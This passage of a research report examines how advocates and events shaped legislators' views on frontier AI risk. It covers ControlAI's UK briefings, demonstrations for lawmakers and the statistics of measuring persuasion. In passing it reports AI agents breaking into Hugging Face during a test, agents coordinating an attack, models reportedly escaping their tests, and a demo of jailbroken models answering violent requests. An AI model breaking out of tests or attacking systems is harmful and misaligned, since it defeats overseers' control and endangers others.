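She also learned not to hurry. When an MP offered to fetch coffee before a short meeting, she declined because the queue was long, but her colleague asked for a black americano. The colleague told her afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want to sell something and leave. The experiment in which lobbyists took legislative staff to dinner gives this a little support.

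A member's party made less difference to the meetings than García Martínez had expected. She noticed a larger effect when the member had a background in computer science, a child working in technology, or an interest in problems that require countries to cooperate, such as climate change. However, the members she met had all agreed to discuss the subject, so the Conservatives among them may have been more like the Labour members than like other Conservatives.

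All these lessons come from one experienced adviser's impressions of her own meetings, and she changed several things as she went along. They are useful for preparing a first meeting, but nobody can tell from them how many signatures any one change produced.

### Faster than other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest at the start and invite criticism. The table shows ControlAI and three of the other campaigns, with the annual rates calculated from their figures.

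| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Duration | Staff on parliamentary work | Gained per year | Per year and staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

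ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for a group of its size. It is less certain that it gained more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour, because that depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. The campaigns also asked for different things. For the Big Ask, MPs added their names to a parliamentary motion, which lgonza considers a small commitment. Some people consider ControlAI's statement a larger commitment, but they support its campaign.

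They also argue that ControlAI had none of the other campaigns' advantages, including favourable public opinion. Yet they count a poll in which 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum as an advantage for the People's Pledge, while ControlAI's own polling with YouGov found that 87% of the British public would make AI developers prove their systems safe before release. García Martínez takes the YouGov poll to her meetings. Public opinion was hardly against ControlAI, although few respondents may have been thinking about superintelligence when they answered.

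It is too early to compare the results of the Big Ask and ControlAI's campaign. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and MPs had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote. In September the government declined to back a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked for, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

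### Canada, the United States and the companies

One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the group now claims more than 30 supporters there. Canada's Parliament held several hearings on the risks of AI, where two ControlAI staff testified. The Canadian campaign asks lawmakers to support a ban on superintelligence, so its results are not directly comparable with the British ones.

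In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices, over a similar period, so most of the audience were staff. ControlAI counts briefings and constituent messages there rather than supporters, so there is no American signing rate to compare with the British one. Its tools have helped citizens send officials over 195,000 messages, but far fewer people wrote them. Andrea earlier gave totals for both countries of 160,000 messages from 30,000 people, or about five each.

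Companies have far more access to governments than advocates do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In meetings at the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. However, companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members, whose meetings nobody has to publish. Even so, several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits.

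Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes, though many of them presumably worked on other subjects. She also reports that companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two political funds to oppose candidates they considered unfriendly to AI development. A member of Congress who finds a briefing convincing may still decide against taking a public position that could draw this opposition.

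Companies don't always play down the danger. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI held several briefings for congressional committees in one week in April, and Anthropic regularly briefs staff on what its models can do and what this means for national security. Some congressional staff may therefore first hear about a frontier AI risk from the company that built the model.

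Neither set of meetings shows who is more persuasive. The count of ministerial meetings measures access, and ControlAI's signatures come from people who had just spent 45 minutes hearing one side. The briefing's effect may fade within days, as in Coppock's experiments, so it would be useful to know how many of ControlAI's supporters would sign again a year later, after the companies had replied.

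### How nearly half could sign without changing their minds

A high signing rate proves little about persuasion, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Parliament has 1,400 members and that 140 of them already agree with a campaign's statement but have never had occasion to say so. Half of these sympathisers accept a meeting, compared with 7% of everyone else. If every sympathiser who attends signs and nobody else does, about 44% of the members who attend will sign, though none of the signers has changed their mind.

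| | Members | Meetings | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already agree | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Do not agree | 1,260 | 88 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 158 | 70 |

The signing rate is 44% (70 of 158), close to ControlAI's, although the briefings have changed no one's mind. ControlAI excludes politicians who had already backed its campaign, but this would not help here because none of the 140 had done so.

The campaign in the example still achieved something by turning 70 silent sympathisers into public supporters. The real campaign probably persuaded some lawmakers as well. Andrea writes that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence and who leave as supporters. They can't have already agreed with an argument they had never heard, but some may have distrusted technology companies for years and been ready to sign almost any call to regulate them.

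Randomising the order of invitations would help to separate persuasion from recruitment. ControlAI cannot meet everyone in the same month, so a lottery could decide which 700 members it invites now and which 700 it invites in six months. It should also send the statement to all 1,400 at the start. Otherwise more of the first group would sign merely because they had the chance. In the example above, sympathisers in both groups could sign the letter, so the invitations would make no difference to the number of signatures.

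Low take-up would make even this trial imprecise. Suppose that 5% of the later group sign the letter. In the first group, 5% would have signed it too, and 79 members accept a meeting. If a fifth of those 79 sign only because of what they hear, that adds 16 signatures and brings the rate to about 7.3%. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 700 + 0.073 × 0.927 / 700) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points,

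so the trial would often miss this gain of 2.3 points. It could reliably detect an effect only if roughly a third of the meetings produced a signature that the letter would not have. Conversations between the two groups could narrow the gap further.

ControlAI could get a more precise answer by holding the lottery after members had accepted a meeting. With 158 acceptances, it would brief 79 members immediately and ask the other 79 to wait three months. Shortly before the second group's meetings, it would ask both groups how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If their answers varied as much as those in the earlier example of 252 parliamentarians, the minimum detectable effect would be about 11 points. The result would apply only to members willing to attend, but those are the people an adviser briefs. This design would also measure belief directly, unlike a count of signatures.

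### Letting lawmakers see for themselves

Many of the people advisers brief cannot picture the danger being described. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. So several groups have shown lawmakers what AI systems can do.

The Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) is a non-profit that two software engineers founded after ChatGPT's release. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes how CivAI uses public information about a person to create fake emails, news stories, images and recordings. CivAI showed legislative staff in Sacramento a demonstration based on the California legislator Josh Lowenthal, with his permission. It has also presented to a group of state lawmakers from across the country and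 testified before a Texas House committee. It does not recommend particular policies.

Lowenthal called the demonstration "a wake-up call for policymakers". He was already a technology entrepreneur with a seat on the committee that handles privacy, so his praise is weak evidence of how a sceptical or uninterested member would react. The demonstration dealt mainly with fraud and disinformation. CivAI has since built one on how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks, which is much closer to frontier AI risk.

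In April 2026, researchers funded by or working with the Department of Homeland Security gave members of the US House a closed demonstration of AI models without their usual safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. Members could question the models directly, and saw them answer requests for help with serious violence, which ordinary versions refuse. Afterwards, several Republicans told reporters they were alarmed, and one stressed how easily anybody could obtain such models.

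The demonstration clearly showed the effect of removing the safeguards. A member cannot as easily judge in a few seconds whether an answer would work, since a frightening answer can be wrong, or whether it adds anything to what a search engine would find. The size of the risk depends heavily on both.

Companies also give demonstrations. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed the House Homeland Security Committee how its Mythos model finds weaknesses in software. A committee aide told CyberScoop that the session had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models, so they could fix weaknesses before foreign adversaries exploited them. A campaigner for a ban could have concluded from the same session that nobody should build anything more powerful. Lawmakers who see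 a demonstration may therefore agree on whether the danger is real but remain as divided as before over the remedy.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these demonstrations changed what lawmakers believe. The published evidence is what a few people said soon afterwards, when the impression was strongest. Attendees who were bored had little reason to talk to a reporter, so their reactions are probably underrepresented.

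CivAI's demonstration would suit an experiment because people outside CivAI can give it. Michael Moore, who is responsible for information security at the Arizona secretary of state's office, has shown it to election officials from the state's 15 counties. A researcher could give the demonstration to randomly chosen legislative offices and a written account of the same facts to others. A month later, she would ask both groups how likely they thought various harms were, including some the demonstration had not covered. If the demonstration had raised estimates for all the harms equally, it would have made legislative offices more nervous about AI without teaching them much about any particular danger.

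## How the incidents and warnings of 2026 changed what legislators said

News events in 2026 resembled demonstrations, except that they reached every legislator at once rather than a few dozen people in one room. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. More legislators then began to talk about losing control of AI, and they were still talking about it in early December, though Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Because everybody heard the news, there was no control group, so it is hard to tell what prompted legislators to speak or whether their beliefs changed at all.

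### What Congress feared in April

The House roundtable of 16 April was held three months before OpenAI's disclosure. According to Rep. Min's office, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Many members were anxious about Anthropic's Mythos model and its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. But Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

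So members of both parties were already saying they feared catastrophe before the summer. But the roundtable is a weak baseline because it covers one subcommittee on one day, and a reporter chose what to quote.

### From the break-in to the resignation

The first bill came within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill fits the incident badly because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu and Moran had probably written most of the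 bill before they heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

Coxon resigned on 8 September, seven weeks after the disclosure. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused them of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI companies' staff, and that it included lawmakers who seldom take a strong part in debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, including Patty Murray, the party's most senior senator on government spending. Fewer Republicans joined, but one, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special House session on AI.

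Within days, Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in. Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing, where LaCasse expected them to hear from Geoffrey Hinton and from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. Later that month, Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place.

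Others besides Coxon warned Congress that week. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". The dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of Coxon's posts from the effect of these other messages.

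### Who changed position

To show that a politician changed, one needs an earlier statement by the same person. Four cases come close.

| Politician | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Yassamin Ansari, Democrat | April: worried about AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy use and the climate | November: wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Ted Cruz, Republican | 2025: heard Elon Musk put the odds that AI destroys humanity at 10–20% | September: calls AI "scary stuff" and points to a bill on catastrophic risks |
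| Darren Jones, Labour | May: felt "perfectly able" to regulate in a pro-innovation way | September: wants the United Nations to intervene on superintelligence |
| Andy Burnham, Labour | September: his government rejects a ban on superintelligence | November: warns that AI is at a "tipping point" |

Ansari's change is the clearest. She helped introduce the House version of the ban in September, and after the election she wanted it at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. However, the April article recorded only the concerns she raised at one meeting, so she may already have feared superintelligence and chosen to talk about something else.

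Cruz had heard a similar number from Musk the year before. He told a television programme that he had read all of Coxon's posts, and he recalled reacting to Musk's estimate with "holy crap". He had evidently found the risk alarming long before September, so he may have changed what he was willing to do about it more than what he believed.

LaCasse cites sources who said that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But CNA reports that Thune had already spent "quite a while" on the bill by late July, so the resignation may have sped up work on it but cannot have started it.

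*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote that incidents of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They were asking for a vote on their own bill to test advanced AI, S. 2938. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so theirs came well before Sanders's September bill, S. 5493. Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore wanted such tests well before the incidents, and the doubts they mentioned were presumably other people's.

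### Who did not, and what Trump told them

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to "self-police" and feared that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any proposal to get a vote soon, but that remark was about the Senate's schedule and is little evidence of how he judges the danger.

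President Trump gave Republicans a reason to stay sceptical. On 10 September, according to The Indian Express, he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Four days later he called the idea a "hoax" on social media and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. This was a group cue of the kind Coppock describes. It contained no evidence about AI but signalled to Republicans that people on their side did not believe the warnings.

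Some Republicans did not follow Trump's lead. Thom Tillis, who was retiring from the Senate, disputed the word "hoax" in Trump's post but still wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Two days after the post, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill without a formal vote. He told Semafor that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

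Trump's cue to Republicans was also less consistent than the word "hoax" suggests. He had earlier favoured kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On 29 September he signed a voluntary AI safety accord with the heads of six technology companies. A Republican could follow him and still support some safeguards, as long as they were not required by law.

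The Senate talks had stalled by that date. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, and he and Klobuchar told Semafor that their committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Trump's opposition may have contributed, but so may a crowded calendar and real disagreement over the text.

### Westminster

Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning cannot have prompted it. ControlAI had drafted the bill, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) places it in the aftermath of the summer's incidents. Sobel already supported the campaign.

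The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers followed on 11 September. It asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. At least one signatory, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, already supported regulation. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names him as a leader of ControlAI's earlier push for binding rules, though signing a call for a ban went further. Comparing the letter's signatories with ControlAI's list of supporters would show how many were new to the cause and how many had only hardened their position.

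The government refused to support the bill and rejected a kill switch. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, set for 13 November, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

Darren Jones changed his tone more than most. In May, when he was a senior minister, he wanted Britain to take a "big bet" on new technologies, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026). In September he wrote an open letter about "the unsafe development of super intelligence", arguing that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. But Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister between the two statements, and Jones seems to have written the letter as an ordinary MP. He may have held the same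 view in May but been unable to express it.

Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was close to improving itself without human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for international agreement on four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers, and announces a cabinet committee on AI, but not a ban.

Most of Burnham's reasons arose after the September letter. The government's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, and he had just questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An attack he described as AI-enabled had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) adds that the institute was still "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would progress. Burnham's position on the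 risk changed a lot in under three months, but his position on the remedy changed much less.

### After the midterms

Several legislators kept talking about AI after the November election, which suggests that they had not raised it only to win votes. Cruz said he still hoped that both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

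On 19 November, Moran and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) gives the July break-in as a reason for the caucus and names 29 members, including the three chairs. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, points out is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer were already among the most concerned members in January. Of the eight members named in the account of the April roundtable, only Ansari was a founding member of the caucus.

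The announcement also claims that Anthropic's models "escaped" their tests in three other incidents. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's account suggests that the models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. A legislator who relies on the announcement could therefore misunderstand what the models did, while still drawing the right general lesson about weak safeguards.

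None of this had produced a law by 4 December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The kill-switch bill was still in committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on frontier AI, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The nearest thing to a relevant floor vote was on 9 November, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with data centres' electricity costs. That bill, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would do nothing about loss of control.

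The lack of a law is poor evidence that legislators were insincere. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Congress could have far more worried members than it did in April and still pass no law.

The election also makes persuasion harder to measure. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and some of the new members campaigned on AI. Congress will probably sound more worried about AI in January 2027 even if no returning member has changed their mind, so a fair comparison has to follow the same legislators over time.

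### Four explanations

Legislators' own statements suggest that the new evidence was the main reason for the change. The caucus and the Hawley–Blumenthal letter both cite the incidents, and participants in Engagious' focus groups also seemed to take AI risk more seriously after hearing about the break-in. The timing fits this explanation less well, because concern in Congress rose sharply in September, after a warning that mostly revealed what people inside the companies believed. The House was in recess that week, so the summer recess cannot fully explain the delay. But evidence kept arriving in the meantime, including Anthropic's disclosures and reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack.

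Coxon's position as an insider probably helped. A policy adviser told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Hindustan Times carried, that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Cruz's stronger response also fits this, since Musk runs an AI company and Coxon had just left one. But being an insider was not enough, since earlier insiders had warned of similar dangers and drawn a narrower response. It also didn't protect Coxon from suspicion. Cruz shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon denied it, saying the decision to leave was his own.

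Public pressure is a serious rival explanation. Coxon's warning came eight weeks before an election and spread very widely. Foster said that AI was often the top issue when he talked to voters. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, although this figure combines fear of AI with anger about local building projects. The pressure continued after election day. Senator John Hickenlooper urged his party's leaders to treat the next two years as an "audition" before the presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities. Statements that legislators continued to make after the midterms are therefore only weak evidence of sincere belief.

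Earlier work best explains what legislators proposed. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill from the previous Congress, and ControlAI had given Sobel a text. Earlier work is a weaker explanation for why legislators such as Murray and Luna spoke up, unless someone had quietly briefed them.

The most plausible account combines all four. The incidents made the danger easier to believe, Coxon and the coverage he attracted gave politicians a reason to speak that week, and some of them had a bill ready because of earlier work. This account rests on the order of events and on what politicians chose to say in public, so it could easily be wrong about how much each part mattered.

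### Data that could separate them

The easiest first step would be to repeat the automated scoring of members' statements in *What Washington Says About AGI* for every month of 2026. A researcher could then compare three periods: before 21 July, from then until 7 September, and after Coxon's resignation. If most members who began to mention loss of control did so in the second period, that would suggest the incidents had more influence than the resignation. Social media posts and press releases would work better than speeches for this, because members keep publishing them during recess.

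Retiring members such as Tillis, who had no election to win, would help test the role of public pressure. If they changed as much as members in close races, fear of voters would explain less of the shift. But retiring Republicans also had less to fear from Trump, so the comparison would work best among Democrats.

Testing the groundwork explanation would require the dates of briefings. ControlAI has these dates for Westminster, where it has met enough members to allow a comparison. The figures below are invented and show the share of MPs who had spoken publicly about losing control of AI.

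| | By June | By December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed before July | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Never briefed | 4% | 14% | +10 points |

The share rose ten points more among briefed MPs than among unbriefed MPs, which suggests that a briefing prepared MPs to respond to the news. But the share grew three and a half times among unbriefed MPs and less than doubled among briefed MPs, which suggests the opposite. The researcher would have to decide in advance which comparison matters and explain why.

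MPs who accept a briefing may already be more open to the subject, so a fairer control group would be MPs who had accepted an invitation by July but were still waiting for their meeting. There may be only a few dozen of them, so this comparison might miss even a large effect.

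## Whether a finding of no effect carries over to other legislators

A researcher who briefs a few dozen legislators and finds no effect must meet two requirements before concluding that briefings don't work on legislators. First, she must show that the briefing had little effect on the legislators she tested, which small studies usually fail to do. She then needs a reason to think that other legislators, messages, outcomes and settings are similar enough for the result to apply to them.

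### What a null result shows about its own sample

The 2.8 standard errors in a minimum detectable effect come from two requirements. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. For the estimate to be significant 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total.

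Suppose that the 129 legislators who answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues had formed two equal groups, and that one group had read a warning about frontier AI. The minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations, would have been

2.8 × √(1/64.5 + 1/64.5) ≈ 0.49.

An effect that large would move a legislator from the middle of the control group to above 69% of it. Few messages have that much effect. Coppock puts the typical effect of an article or video at about five percentage points, which is 0.1 standard deviations on a question that splits people evenly. To detect that reliably, a study would need about 3,140 legislators, more than 40% of all the state legislators in the country. At a response rate of 2%, the researcher would have to invite about 157,000 state legislators, which is more than 20 times the number there are.

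A null result from the smaller study would be only weak evidence that the warning does nothing. If the warning had no effect, the study of 129 legislators would produce a null result 95% of the time. If it had a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would still produce one 91% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that the warning does nothing from 50% to 51%. A null result from 3,140 legislators should raise it from 50% to 83%.

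Many political science studies are unlikely to detect an effect that really exists. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) cites an estimate that the average study in the field has an 11% chance of detecting a real effect, which is known as its statistical power.

### Showing that an effect is small

An equivalence test can show that two messages work about equally well, or that one message does too little to matter. An experiment in Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials can serve as an example. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Those who had read the prompt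 answered 0.12 points more positively than the others, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27.

The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from about −0.01 to 0.25. A researcher who had decided in advance that shifts of less than 0.3 points don't matter could conclude that the prompt made no important difference, but one who had set the limit at 0.2 could not. Researchers have to set the limit before they see the interval, because afterwards they could choose one that gives the answer they want.

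The result is more informative about shifts towards worry than about shifts away from it. Even the wider 95% interval allows thinking about today's children to make officials more worried about AI by at most 0.03 points. This is useful for any advocate who planned to open a briefing with those two sentences in the hope of raising concern.

Claims about legislators with firm beliefs need much larger samples. The table gives minimum detectable effects in standard deviations, assuming that one legislator in five has firm beliefs and that the researcher splits each group evenly.

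| Legislators who answer | Everyone | Firm believers only | Difference between firm believers and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3,140 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The last column matters because researchers often find a significant effect among open-minded people and no significant effect among firm believers, then conclude that the message works only on the first group. To support that conclusion, they have to show that the two effects differ, which takes the most data of all. Firm believers who reason well should also move less, so the effect on them is even harder to detect.

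### Legislators who didn't answer

Even if a study shows convincingly that a message had little effect on its own sample, the result may not hold elsewhere. Social scientists usually divide this question of external validity into four parts: whether the result would hold for other people, other versions of the message, other outcomes and other settings. Each part has to be asked about a specific target, since a result may carry over from Ohio's legislature to Indiana's but not to the US Senate.

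With a survey of legislators, the nearest target is the members who ignored it. If 2% answer, then

average effect = 0.02 × effect on those who answer + 0.98 × effect on everyone else.

Even a perfectly precise zero for the first group would leave the average almost entirely open.

Researchers can correct for some differences between a sample and all legislators. Jacobson and colleagues' sample was 33% Democrats and 65% Republicans, compared with 45% and 54% of all state legislators. If a briefing moved Democrats by ten points and nobody else, the average effect would be 3.3 points in the sample and 4.5 points among all legislators. Giving Democrats' answers more weight would close this gap. But weighting can't correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the members who deleted the email are.

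Members who answer a survey about AI are probably among the most attentive. If a warning doesn't change their views, it may well not change the views of colleagues who would barely read it. But attentive members may have heard the arguments already. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk changed their estimates much less than people who had heard a little. The majority who don't answer could therefore be easier to persuade, and they can be reached. All 76 state legislators whom Zelizer asked for a meeting agreed to one.

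Aides may also have filled in some of the forms. An aide who finds a warning convincing might still report her boss's long-held view, which would make the message look weaker than it was. A null result among state legislators may not hold in Congress, where members have more staff to follow up a warning but face more pressure from party leaders.

### Whether the public can stand in for politicians

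If politicians respond to messages much as other people do, researchers could test AI messages on thousands of volunteers instead of legislators. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared 162 effects on elites with the matching effects on the public. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, only 19 of the pairs (12%) differed significantly.

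This result gives only limited support for using cheaper samples, because a difference that isn't significant may still be large, and many of the elite samples were small. Guntermann and Lenz also noted that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on anyone. A message that does nothing will have the same effect on senators and students, which tells researchers little about messages that work. They therefore removed 23 comparisons, such as placebos, merged similar ones, and looked separately at the treatments that had changed somebody's answers.

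| Treatments compared | Share where elites and the public differed significantly |
|---|---|
| All 162 | 12% |
| The 90 left after removals and merging | 23% |
| The 28 that affected the public | 43% |
| The 30 that affected elites | 63% |

The last two figures probably exaggerate the difference. In a small elite sample, an effect is more likely to be significant when chance has inflated the estimate, which also makes it look different from the public's. Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions, and Kertzer's overall finding held up in most of their checks. More recently, Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, found in five experiments that local politicians, state legislators and the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

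Kertzer's analysis therefore justifies using tests on the public to choose which AI messages to test on legislators. A message that clearly raises the public's estimate of a risk will probably push legislators the same way, though the size of the effect may differ. The analysis gives much less reason to drop a message because it had no effect on the public, since it includes too few effective treatments to show how often a message that fails with the public succeeds with politicians.

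Testing a message about public opinion on the public is an especially poor way to predict its effect on legislators. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public and found that elites overestimated how isolationist Americans are. A poll showing that most voters want AI companies to prove their systems are safe may surprise a senator who had assumed that only activists cared, even if voters already knew it.

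### A paragraph and a series of meetings

Hatz and colleagues' prompt took a few seconds to read and contained no information about AI, so its failure to make officials more worried is very little evidence about the effect of a 45-minute briefing. A longer message gives the speaker time to find out what a legislator doubts and respond, and a second visitor can repeat it. Zelizer's briefings, for example, seemed to work best when a legislator's officemate had one too.

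A finding that a short text had no effect probably also applies to long meetings with legislators who object to government involvement rather than to the evidence of danger, unless the meeting addresses that objection.

When a message doesn't change people's views, researchers can check whether they took it in and were unconvinced, or never took it in. A legislator who has just read that an AI system broke into another company's computers should be able to say afterwards what the system did. If she can't, her unchanged opinion doesn't show that the evidence was unconvincing. Of the 139 comparisons that Guntermann and Lenz kept before merging, only 13 included such a check.

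### Beliefs, signatures and the time between them

A briefing can change legislators' beliefs without getting them to sign, and they can also sign only as a favour. When a message works through friendship or party loyalty, finding no effect on either beliefs or signatures is therefore poor evidence about the other.

A finding of no effect is better evidence when the message works only through facts. If a technical report does not change legislators' estimates of the danger, it is hard to see why it would make them propose a law.

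A finding of no effect can also depend on when legislators were surveyed. A survey six weeks after a briefing may find nothing because the effect has faded, and one the same afternoon may be too early if the legislator needs to talk to her staff first.

### Old results and new settings

Researchers can reweight a sample with too many Republicans if it also contains Democrats, but they can't reweight a 2023 study to describe legislators in 2026, because nobody in the sample had yet lived through the later events. A study of a single legislature with strict party discipline has the same problem, because every legislator in it is subject to that discipline. To apply its result to legislatures with weaker discipline, researchers need a theory of how party discipline changes the effect, which they can't get from that study alone.

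Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that social scientists make potentially large errors when they combine results from different years about things that change quickly. AI is an obvious case. The experiment by Hatz and colleagues ran both before and after ChatGPT's release, but it ended three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who found a warning far-fetched in 2023 might have found it realistic by the autumn of 2026, so an old null result could easily be out of date.

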